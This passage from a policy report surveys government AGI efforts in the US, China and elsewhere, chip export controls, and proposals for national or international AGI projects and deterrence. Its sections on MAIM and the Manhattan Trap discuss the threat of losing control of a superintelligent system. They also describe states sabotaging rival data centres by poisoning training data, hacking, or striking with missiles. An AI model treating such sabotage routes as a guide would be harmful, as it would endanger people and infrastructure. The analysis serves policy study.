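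The Pentagon deals directly with frontier laboratories mostly as a customer. In June and July 2025 its AI office, now the Super Intelligence Office, signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for prototypes to use in combat and administration. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI's when it announced the deal. Even the full $200 million would have covered less than 1% of OpenAI's costs in 2025.

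In early 2026 the Pentagon, a customer of Anthropic, demanded that the company let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged that designation in court. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement to supply classified networks, though it said the agreement contained similar limits. A developer has less power to insist on a safeguard when the government can turn to a rival.

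### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named in the announcement were:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
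- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

Clayton is a lawyer who previously chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he has never been an AI researcher and the Force will not operate as a research laboratory. DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that his appointment puts an intelligence chief in charge of broad discussions about domestic technology and the economy. Intelligence chiefs usually assess foreign threats, so Clayton may give more weight to China's progress than an official responsible for product safety would.

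The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. It will also review how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter only in mid-October. If the 120 days began then, the deadline would be nearly two weeks later.

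The administration has reportedly disclosed no budget for the Force and given it no regulatory powers. But the Force has told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it will not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). To act on that warning, it would have to rely on the powers its members hold in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue companies, and the Pentagon can withhold contracts.

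So far the Force has worked mainly through agreement. On 3 December its members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed on dates, including the end of December for hiring outside auditors.

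The Justice Department set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, including misuse by foreign governments and criminals, and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It also took over an earlier task force that had concentrated on challenging state AI laws, so it offers American developers some protection from both foreign theft and state regulation. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the arrangement will slow some investigations, because prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open a case or bring charges.

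The new Congress, elected in November 2026, takes office in January 2027. The Force's report and the Pentagon committee's should both arrive within about six weeks of that, before Congress has settled the next year's budget. Either report could recommend a federal AGI programme, but Congress would have to fund it.

### A private race with public support

| Step | Federal money | The government's part |
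|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | None | Proposed a state AGI programme, which Congress has not created |
| Stargate, January 2025 | None | Supported private builders |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None of its own | Supported private builders |
| Defence agreements, June and July 2025 | Up to $800 million in total | Bought from private builders |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | More than $320 million announced in its first weeks | Funds AI for science |
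| Pentagon steering committee, December 2025 | No money to build AI | Studies and plans for AGI |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | None disclosed | Coordinates policy |

On the public evidence, the US government does not run an AGI programme. It has organised staff and can obtain enough computing power, but it has not said that it intends to build human-level AI itself. Trump says he wants America to lead the world in "super intelligence", but his order defines that term as AI of any kind, so the statement does not count as declaring that goal. No national laboratory has shown a general-purpose model near the frontier either.

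A classified programme would not appear in this evidence. But one that trained its own frontier models would be hard to hide, because it would need an enormous supply of chips and electricity, and researchers whose departure the leading companies would notice. A secret project to adapt a company's existing model for military use would be far easier to hide, but it would not be a separate AGI programme.

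The US government supports companies that are trying to build AGI, mostly in ways that add little to federal spending on AI, such as faster permits and lawsuits against state regulations. It has spent far more on chip factories, for which a 2022 law set aside $39 billion in subsidies. The subsidies help AI developers indirectly, but the factories also make chips for cars, phones and weapons.

Federal support affects the race even without a state competitor. By helping several companies, the government makes it easier for each to expand and does little to make any of them wait. The administration's challenges to state laws weaken an outside pressure that can keep competing companies careful. The voluntary accord adds another pressure, but a weaker one than state laws.

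### The argument over being first

Clayton has summed up the administration's view as "The risk of not being first is high." Officials argue that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States. Helberg, who later joined the Trump administration as an under secretary of state, told Reuters in 2024 that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, according to the forum post *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*. He was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, and this is a reason to check his evidence, though it does not make his argument wrong.

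The argument is most persuasive for abilities that could decide a conflict quickly. If a model could find weaknesses in most of an opponent's computer networks, a six-month lead might be long enough to use that ability. Helberg's historical point supports the case for an AGI race less well, because it is about being first to exploit a technology, and the country that invents a technology does not always use it best. Ball compares AGI to electricity. Armies depend on electricity for almost everything, but nobody would have tried to win a race for it with a single secret project. If AGI spreads in the same way, how widely a country adopts it may matter more than whether its companies reach it a few months early.

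Ball also doubts that the United States would win a race run by governments. He quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build an enormous data centre within six months and move its chips there if its leaders chose to. American companies have built very large sites since then, so China's advantage in construction may have shrunk. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes such a site harder to fill.

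In a comment on *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the writer Gwern asks what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year before China. China would know that AGI was possible and have strong reasons to copy it. The United States could try to sabotage the Chinese programmes, sell China access to the technology, or simply enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Gwern argues that a country with no plan for that year has no good reason to race for it. Others might reply that even a temporary lead would let the United States strengthen its defences before a rival could attack, and that being a year behind China would be worse.

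Gwern also relays an account by the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's. After talking to officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024, Hsu reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race and expected to catch up later at lower cost. This is one visitor's impression, and it predates DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's announcement that AGI was its main objective.

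The administration has not explained publicly how it weighs the danger of coming second against the danger of an accident. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". If he were right, there would be little reason to slow down. But his administration has also asked the Force to study the risks and asked companies to monitor whether their models break into other systems. Those requests make sense only if some of the warnings are true, in which case the administration should also consider the danger of moving too fast.

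## China and other governments, 2017 to 2026

The American argument for building AGI first is much stronger if the Chinese government is also trying to build it. China's leaders have seldom mentioned AGI in national policy, and specialists disagree about whether the Chinese term translated as "AGI" has that meaning.

### The official record

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Its best-known target is for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it also aimed for the core AI industry to reach 1 trillion yuan by then. That industry reached more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, according to official figures relayed in 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, though officials may have changed which companies they count.

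Local governments were quicker to put general AI in the titles of their policies. Beijing's city government published "Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence in Beijing" in May 2023, soon after the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, briefly mentioned the subject. Shanghai's economic commission followed in April 2025 with its "2025 New Generation AGI Innovation Tasks", the first of which was to build computing facilities for training robots. These translations are from *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

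In August 2025 the State Council launched the "AI Plus" policy to promote the use of AI throughout the economy. It aims for more than 70% uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council set no comparable target for how capable China's best models should be.

The clearest national reference to AGI is in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). One sentence encourages work on AI agents, robotics and several other techniques, and ends with a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter that examined all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, describes this wording as deliberately cautious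 because it implies no date and no confidence in any one method. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that Beijing may be cautious because it doubts that ever-larger models are the only route to more general AI, or because it does not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept.

### General AI or general-purpose AI

The plan uses the term 通用人工智能 (tongyong rengong zhineng). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "for general use". Chinese writers use 通用 to describe both AI that matches people and any system that can do many different jobs. English has separate terms, "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI", so a translator has to choose between them.

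When China first mentioned AGI in a major national policy depends on how a Chinese phrase is translated. Trivium China dates the first mention to 2026. But a commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the same phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, and prefers to translate it as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, thinks in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the meaning has changed. Qian accepts "general-purpose AI" as a safe reading of the 2017 term but not of the 2026 one, because the new plan mentions "general-purpose large models" separately in the next sentence. The planners therefore seem to have had something beyond today's models in mind. That does not prove that they meant AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people,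 and the sentence containing the term does not specify a human standard.

### State laboratories and state money

Some state-backed laboratories are much more explicit, such as the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which has the disputed term in its name. Zhu Song-chun returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found it. He believes that natural abilities such as language and emotion are the real substance of human intelligence. The institute tries to develop AI that learns by interacting with people and forms its own values from their example.

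Shanghai AI Laboratory, also founded in 2020, trains general-purpose models and publishes many of them. Its director, Zhou Bowen, expects the last stage of AGI development to involve machines that learn by acting in the physical world. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-affiliated body, predicts that world models will be the main route to AGI. Unlike language models, which predict the next word in a text, world models predict how an environment will change when a machine acts on it.

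All three have staff and public money, and their leaders talk openly about AGI. They are the closest China has to state AGI programmes. But they fall short on scale, as none has shown a model that competes with those of the leading American companies, or even consistently with those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

The state also supports companies. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital projects in four days. A separate chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. Cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute, and Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025. These subsidies are as useful to a start-up that wants to automate customer service as to one that wants to build AGI. The Washington Times (2025) reports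 that it is hard to determine how much money goes to less conventional routes to AGI.

### The case that China is pursuing AGI by several routes

Hannas and colleagues argue that Americans overlook much of China's work on AGI because they expect it to look like their own. The leading American companies mostly build on large language models, which learn from text, images and other records of the world. Many prominent Chinese scientists believe this will not be enough and favour embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles or simulated bodies that learns from the results of its own actions. A robot can learn what "heavy" means by trying to lift a box, for example, instead of having to infer it from how people use the word.

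The study traces government support for embodied AI from 2023 onwards. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems in stages, ending with AGI. In February 2025 Beijing's city government announced a plan to deploy about 10,000 robots and build a local industry worth 100 billion yuan. In Wuhan, the government is rolling out a "large social simulator" meant to achieve AGI while improving how the city works. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China can enrich itself by spreading AI through the economy and pursue AGI at the same time.

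The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) also presents AGI and adoption, usually treated as alternatives, as goals that support each other. It argues that frontier research gives China control over the technology, while widespread use brings in money and political support. If this is right, the emphasis on adoption in Chinese policy is not evidence against an interest in AGI.

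But most of the recorded measures would make sense even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. China's workforce is shrinking and its labour costs are rising, and robots are an obvious response. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, lists economic growth and military power among the benefits that Chinese policymakers see in embodied AI, and adds AGI only as a possibility. The scientists' statements are better evidence of an interest in AGI, but the scientists do not set the budget. Qian describes state-backed laboratories "creatively interpreting" AI Plus to justify research on AGI, which suggests that their sponsors were not already asking for it.

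### The case that China puts adoption first

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, written testimony to a congressional committee, says that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI to improve many industries and public services, "not to achieve AGI". The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a two-sided race to AGI powerful but misleading.

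The official targets fit this view. AI Plus measures success by how many people and businesses use AI, and more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted some form of it by the end of 2025, according to 24 Chasa. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds the same priority in the new five-year plan. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds a political motive, saying officials want forms of AI they can monitor and steer. Some influential Chinese figures also reject AGI as a national priority. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical problems with what he sees as an American interest in philosophical questions about human existence.

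From the 1950s to 1970, the Chinese state concentrated scientists and money on building an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite, a campaign that Chinese leaders still hold up as a model. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether anything similar is happening with AGI. It concludes, as reproduced in the forum post *Comprehensive up to date resources*, that Xi Jinping has praised this kind of mobilisation in general but has not ordered it for AGI, and that there is no sign of a national effort to pool resources. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Chinese companies put its model into products from WeChat to air conditioners.

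The lack of a mobilisation is more persuasive than the wording of policy documents, because a government can leave a goal out of its plans but would struggle to hide such a large movement of chips and researchers. The evidence supports Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The central government funds some research on AGI and allows companies to pursue it, but has not made it a priority or given it a deadline. Rendall and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they warned that American haste might provoke a race.

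A rival government would still have reason to watch what Chinese laboratories can do, whatever the laboratories call their work. Qian gives two examples. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days, and that it fed records of its agents' work back into training. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Both resemble early steps towards recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used that term. An analyst who searched Chinese documents for mentions of AGI would miss both examples, since the institute, for instance, presented its work as a contribution to AI Plus.

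China's leaders could also change their minds. Some of the professors who favour AGI already have access to them. One of these professors, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session that Xi chaired. If Xi came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would have a decisive advantage, he could redirect state funds and chips quickly.

### What AGI might do to the balance of power

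In *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examines what such an advantage might consist of. He argues that AGI would not automatically make the country that had it dominant, and sets out several ways either country could gain or lose power.

Reaching AGI first might not be enough, because a country also needs factories and chips to make full use of it. An AI that designs better drones is most useful to a country that can manufacture them in large numbers, and China has far more factories than the United States. The United States has the advantage in chips, which are needed to run millions of copies of an AI that can do office work. China could therefore gain ground in some areas even if the United States reached AGI first.

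American companies are months ahead on the usual benchmarks, but these mostly test language models. Stokes also considers whether China's strength in robotics could produce a breakthrough that these benchmarks would not have predicted, if the Chinese scientists are right that intelligence requires a body. Stokes does not claim this is likely, and American companies also work on robots and world models.

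### Private investment in the two countries

Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures leave out a great deal, though people often cite them to show how far behind China is.

These figures omit state money. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman estimated in 2024 that Chinese government venture funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of $8 billion a year. Adding $8 billion to the Chinese figure for 2025 would reduce the ratio to about 14 to one.

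The figures also leave out what companies spend from their own profits, which is how large technology companies in both countries pay for much of their AI. The Goldman Sachs projection for 2026 covers this kind of spending, and its total for five American companies is about 7.5 times its total for four Chinese ones.

Salaries, buildings and electricity also tend to be cheaper in China, so a dollar buys more there, except when it is spent on imported chips. Both comparisons include a lot of work unrelated to AGI, from medical software to cloud storage. The difference in spending on AGI itself is probably large, but nobody has measured it. The gap in compute matters more to the race than the gap in money, because a Chinese company with plenty of cash may still be unable to buy the best chips.

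### How export controls affect the lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and has to train smaller models or spend longer on training. It also has less computing power left to serve customers, whose payments would help fund the next model.

President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025 by agreeing to sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions the Commerce Department attached in January. Nvidia could ship no more than half as many H200s to China and Macau as to customers in the United States, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the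 country. The department approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

China's government then limited the imports itself, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. By November about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had each received only about 10,000. The Hong Kong stock was several times the number of chips OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra, and would have been enough for several very large projects, even allowing for the H200's age.

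China's decision to keep out American chips is some of the best evidence that it is not racing to AGI in the way Washington fears. If the Chinese government had expected the next year or two to decide the contest, it would probably have let the chips in. Instead, it accepted weaker models in the short term to build an independent chip industry. That could still be a sensible way to prepare for a much longer race, in which relying on American chips would leave China vulnerable to a ban.

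The United States tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, and the new rule bars chip exports to foreign data centres that would give Chinese companies remote access. Bulk buyers must certify that they do not serve Chinese customers, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The next day Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The company did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the main advocate of the sales, had lost his job the week before.

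The export controls have never kept all restricted chips out of China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) points out that Chinese developers can also partly make up for missing chips through distillation.

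The controls have therefore probably lengthened the American lead, though by less than the difference in compute suggests. A more precise estimate is hard because nobody knows which models Chinese companies would have built with unrestricted access to chips. The long-term effect is even less certain, because the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers, who may eventually make the controls useless. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of CNAS want the United States to restrict chipmaking equipment as well, because this would limit what China can produce for years, not just what it can buy today.

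Supporters of tighter controls often argue that a longer lead over China would make it safer for American companies to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how long the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She found that in practice they seemed to want it as long as possible. Even a very long lead would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind competing with each other.

### Other governments

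Many other governments have announced large AI programmes, usually under the label "sovereign AI", which means domestic control of models and data centres. A country may want this to keep its public services from depending on a foreign company, or to have a model that works well in its own language. Neither purpose requires human-level AI. A government has an AGI aim only if it says it intends to build AGI or something equivalent.

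| Government | AGI as a stated aim | Main body | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, for research | Ministry of Science and ICT | About ₩1 trillion proposed for AGI; ₩530 billion for domestic models |
| Russia | Yes, as a distant research aim | Ministry of Economic Development | No separate AGI budget published |
| Japan | Close to it, in robotics | Cabinet Office; Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | About ¥1 trillion planned over five years for domestic models |
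| European Union | No | European Commission | €20 billion planned for very large data centres |
| United Kingdom | No | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Technology Innovation Institute; the company G42 | No total published |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Humain, owned by the state's Public Investment Fund | No total published |
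| India | No | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years |

South Korea comes closest to a state AGI programme. In early 2025 its science ministry proposed a 1 trillion won (about $700 million) AGI research project, which would cost less than OpenAI spent in an average fortnight that year. The ministry's better-known effort is a contest among Korean companies to build a domestic model. It chose five teams in August 2025 and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The contest is a clear case of sovereign AI, because its target is based on foreign models rather than human ability.

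Russia's 2019 national AI strategy lists "universal (strong)" AI among the aims of basic research and describes it as able to think and adapt like a person. This definition of human-level AI is plainer than any in China's plans. But the strategy treats building such AI as a difficult, long-term scientific problem, and Western sanctions have made it hard for Russia to buy the chips it would need. Under the three tests, Russia has declared the goal but lacks resources on the relevant scale.

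In 2020, Japan's Cabinet Office set a goal of developing robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, become more intelligent and work alongside people, as part of its Moonshot research programme. Whether this goal amounts to AGI depends on how much the robots would have to be able to do. Japan plans much larger support for domestic AI models through the successor to the ministry that ran the Fifth Generation project.

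In its action plan of April 2025, the European Commission mentions that the next frontier models may lead towards AGI, but the funding it proposes is for computing capacity. Britain's Sovereign AI Unit invests in domestic companies and research, and India's programme subsidises compute and Indian-language models.

The Gulf states may affect the race more by investing than by building their own models. MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that helped finance Stargate, has also invested in OpenAI, and G42 is building a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi whose users include OpenAI. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia both depend on American export licences for their chips, which limits how independent their AI can be. Their money and electricity help AGI companies expand, but those companies decide what to build.

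## Proposals for one project, or for deterrence

Some writers propose ending the rivalry between American laboratories by merging them into a single project run by one or several governments. Others expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Support for both ideas comes mostly from arguments, simple models and comparisons with earlier technologies.

### A national project

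Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, made the best-known case for a national project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted the series to alert American leaders to AGI, as the diplomat George Kennan's "Long Telegram" had alerted them to the Soviet threat. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

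Aschenbrenner argues that a start-up cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, because that would take government vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and guarded data centres. He also thinks no private chief executive should command what may become the world's most powerful weapon. He writes that the laboratories' governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to Altman's dismissal and return. He adds that competing laboratories would struggle to agree to give up part of their lead over China to work on safety, while a single project could decide to do so by itself.

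*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case about security. It claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, but outsiders cannot check this.

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI hacking critical systems, to push officials to act. The break-in at Hugging Face was a milder event of this kind, and the US government responded with a coordinating group and a voluntary accord. His deadline has not passed, but the government has so far done much less than he predicted.

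*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that states depend on steel, electricity and computing for military power but still buy them from companies. A government can leave most of production open and protect only the last few steps, such as the design of a bomber. This works less well for AI, because a thief who copies a finished model's weights needs only chips to run it.

### Control without ownership

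Aschenbrenner does not think the government would have to own the laboratories. It could form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies, or hire them as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Shareholders would keep their stakes, but the government would decide who could see the model and how to use it.

Two deals from 2025 show how far control of a company can differ from ownership. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. The government also took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but no seat on the board. A golden share in an AI company could let the government forbid a training run. But golden shares in three companies would end the race between them only if the government used its vetoes to hold all three back together.

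Another partial version would centralise only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. A closely monitored project would train the basic model, and private companies would adapt it and compete to sell the results, so customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But much recent progress has come from later stages of training, where the companies could go on racing.

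### An international project

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would support it jointly, share the benefits and ban all other advanced AI development. Companies could still build narrow systems. The three did not try to explain how to get governments to agree to the ban or how to enforce it.

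Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which twelve countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council and pays according to its national income. CERN has never needed the power to stop others from building particle accelerators, but an AI laboratory on the same model would only add another competitor unless it could stop others from building human-level AI.

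*An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, draws on the example of Intelsat, which launched communications satellites and gave more votes to countries that invested more. The United States led Intelsat's creation in 1964 and began with about 61% of the votes, but on the most important decisions it needed partners holding at least another 12.5%. Forethought wants the AGI project to have a monopoly, either by treaty or because nobody else can keep up, and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that democracies should run such a project under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside it would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the members would respect their sovereignty.

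The voting rules would determine how easily members could stop the project. Suppose the United States had 51% of the votes and training a stronger model required two thirds. The United States could block the training on its own, but would need partners with about 16% of the votes to go ahead. If the rule instead required two thirds to halt training, any group with just over a third could keep it going. Even a good rule might fail if all the data centres were in one country, because the host could seize them.

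| Proposal | Who would own the model | Who could stop it | How it would keep others out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Companies, the government or both | The US government | Merging Western laboratories; enforcing limits abroad |
| MAGIC | Member states jointly | Member states, by rules still to be written | A worldwide ban on other advanced AI |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member states jointly | A council with one vote per country | No power to do so unless members add a ban |
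| Intelsat-like body | Member states | Members, by weighted vote | A treaty, or a lead that nobody can match |

A narrower monopoly might be easier to enforce. Forethought suggests that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, chiefly automated AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. This would leave companies with products to sell and so reduce their opposition, but it depends on developers being able to separate the two kinds of ability, and Forethought is unsure that they could.

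### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes leaving rival programmes in place and relying on deterrence. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang later joined Meta.

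If one country tries to build superintelligence alone, it may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to disable the project before either can happen. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. A country that expected this response would have little reason to start such a project.

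The threat works only if rivals can see the project. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that hacking a company's phones or messaging software would reveal most of the rest. But the same data centre can serve ordinary customers or run automated AI research. Rendall and colleagues point out that inspectors can't count AI capabilities as they do missiles, and that current ways of measuring them are imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

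Rivals must also be able to disrupt the projects they see. A bribed employee could corrupt the training data, and hackers could damage the cooling or power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long. Saboteurs could strike before it was finished. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium. An AI developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, so sabotage might only delay the project.

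The hardest condition to meet is keeping the conflict limited. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They add that a government might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on what each kind of attack means.

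Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than MAIM. A country can wait until missiles are on their way and still retaliate, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on a judgement about a rival's research. Very rapid self-improvement would be the clearest warning, but it would also leave the least time to act. MAIM therefore seems more likely to deter an obvious national crash programme than gradual progress by several companies selling popular products.

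### The Manhattan Trap

A country could also decide that it was safer not to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race would be self-defeating under the same two assumptions used to argue for it: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this.

If the advantage were decisive, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to get ahead of all its rivals, which would leave little time to develop controls. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

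Better security would not solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, the rival keeps up, and if they cannot, it has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack. It might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know about the project, but the project's size makes secrecy unlikely. Or it might hold off because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave time for safety.

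They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The paper's table appears to reverse the other two payoffs, but its argument requires 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

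This result depends on the payoff a state gets for racing when the other does not. If a government valued that payoff at 12, racing would be better whatever the other state did, and the two states would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states care most about survival, but a leader who trusted the engineers and wanted supremacy might disagree.

They also give an example in which even a cautious government would race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision.

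Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks harder now that companies openly pursuing superintelligence use the same kind of chips to train the models they sell. Their argument also applies less to companies racing for profit, which can benefit from racing without a decisive military advantage.

### One Western project or several

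Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if the West merged its AGI efforts. Companies would no longer have to beat each other to market, although teams inside the project might still compete. The West would also lose the benefits of competition. For example, rivals have an incentive to look for faults in each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Regulation might reduce harmful racing without a merger.

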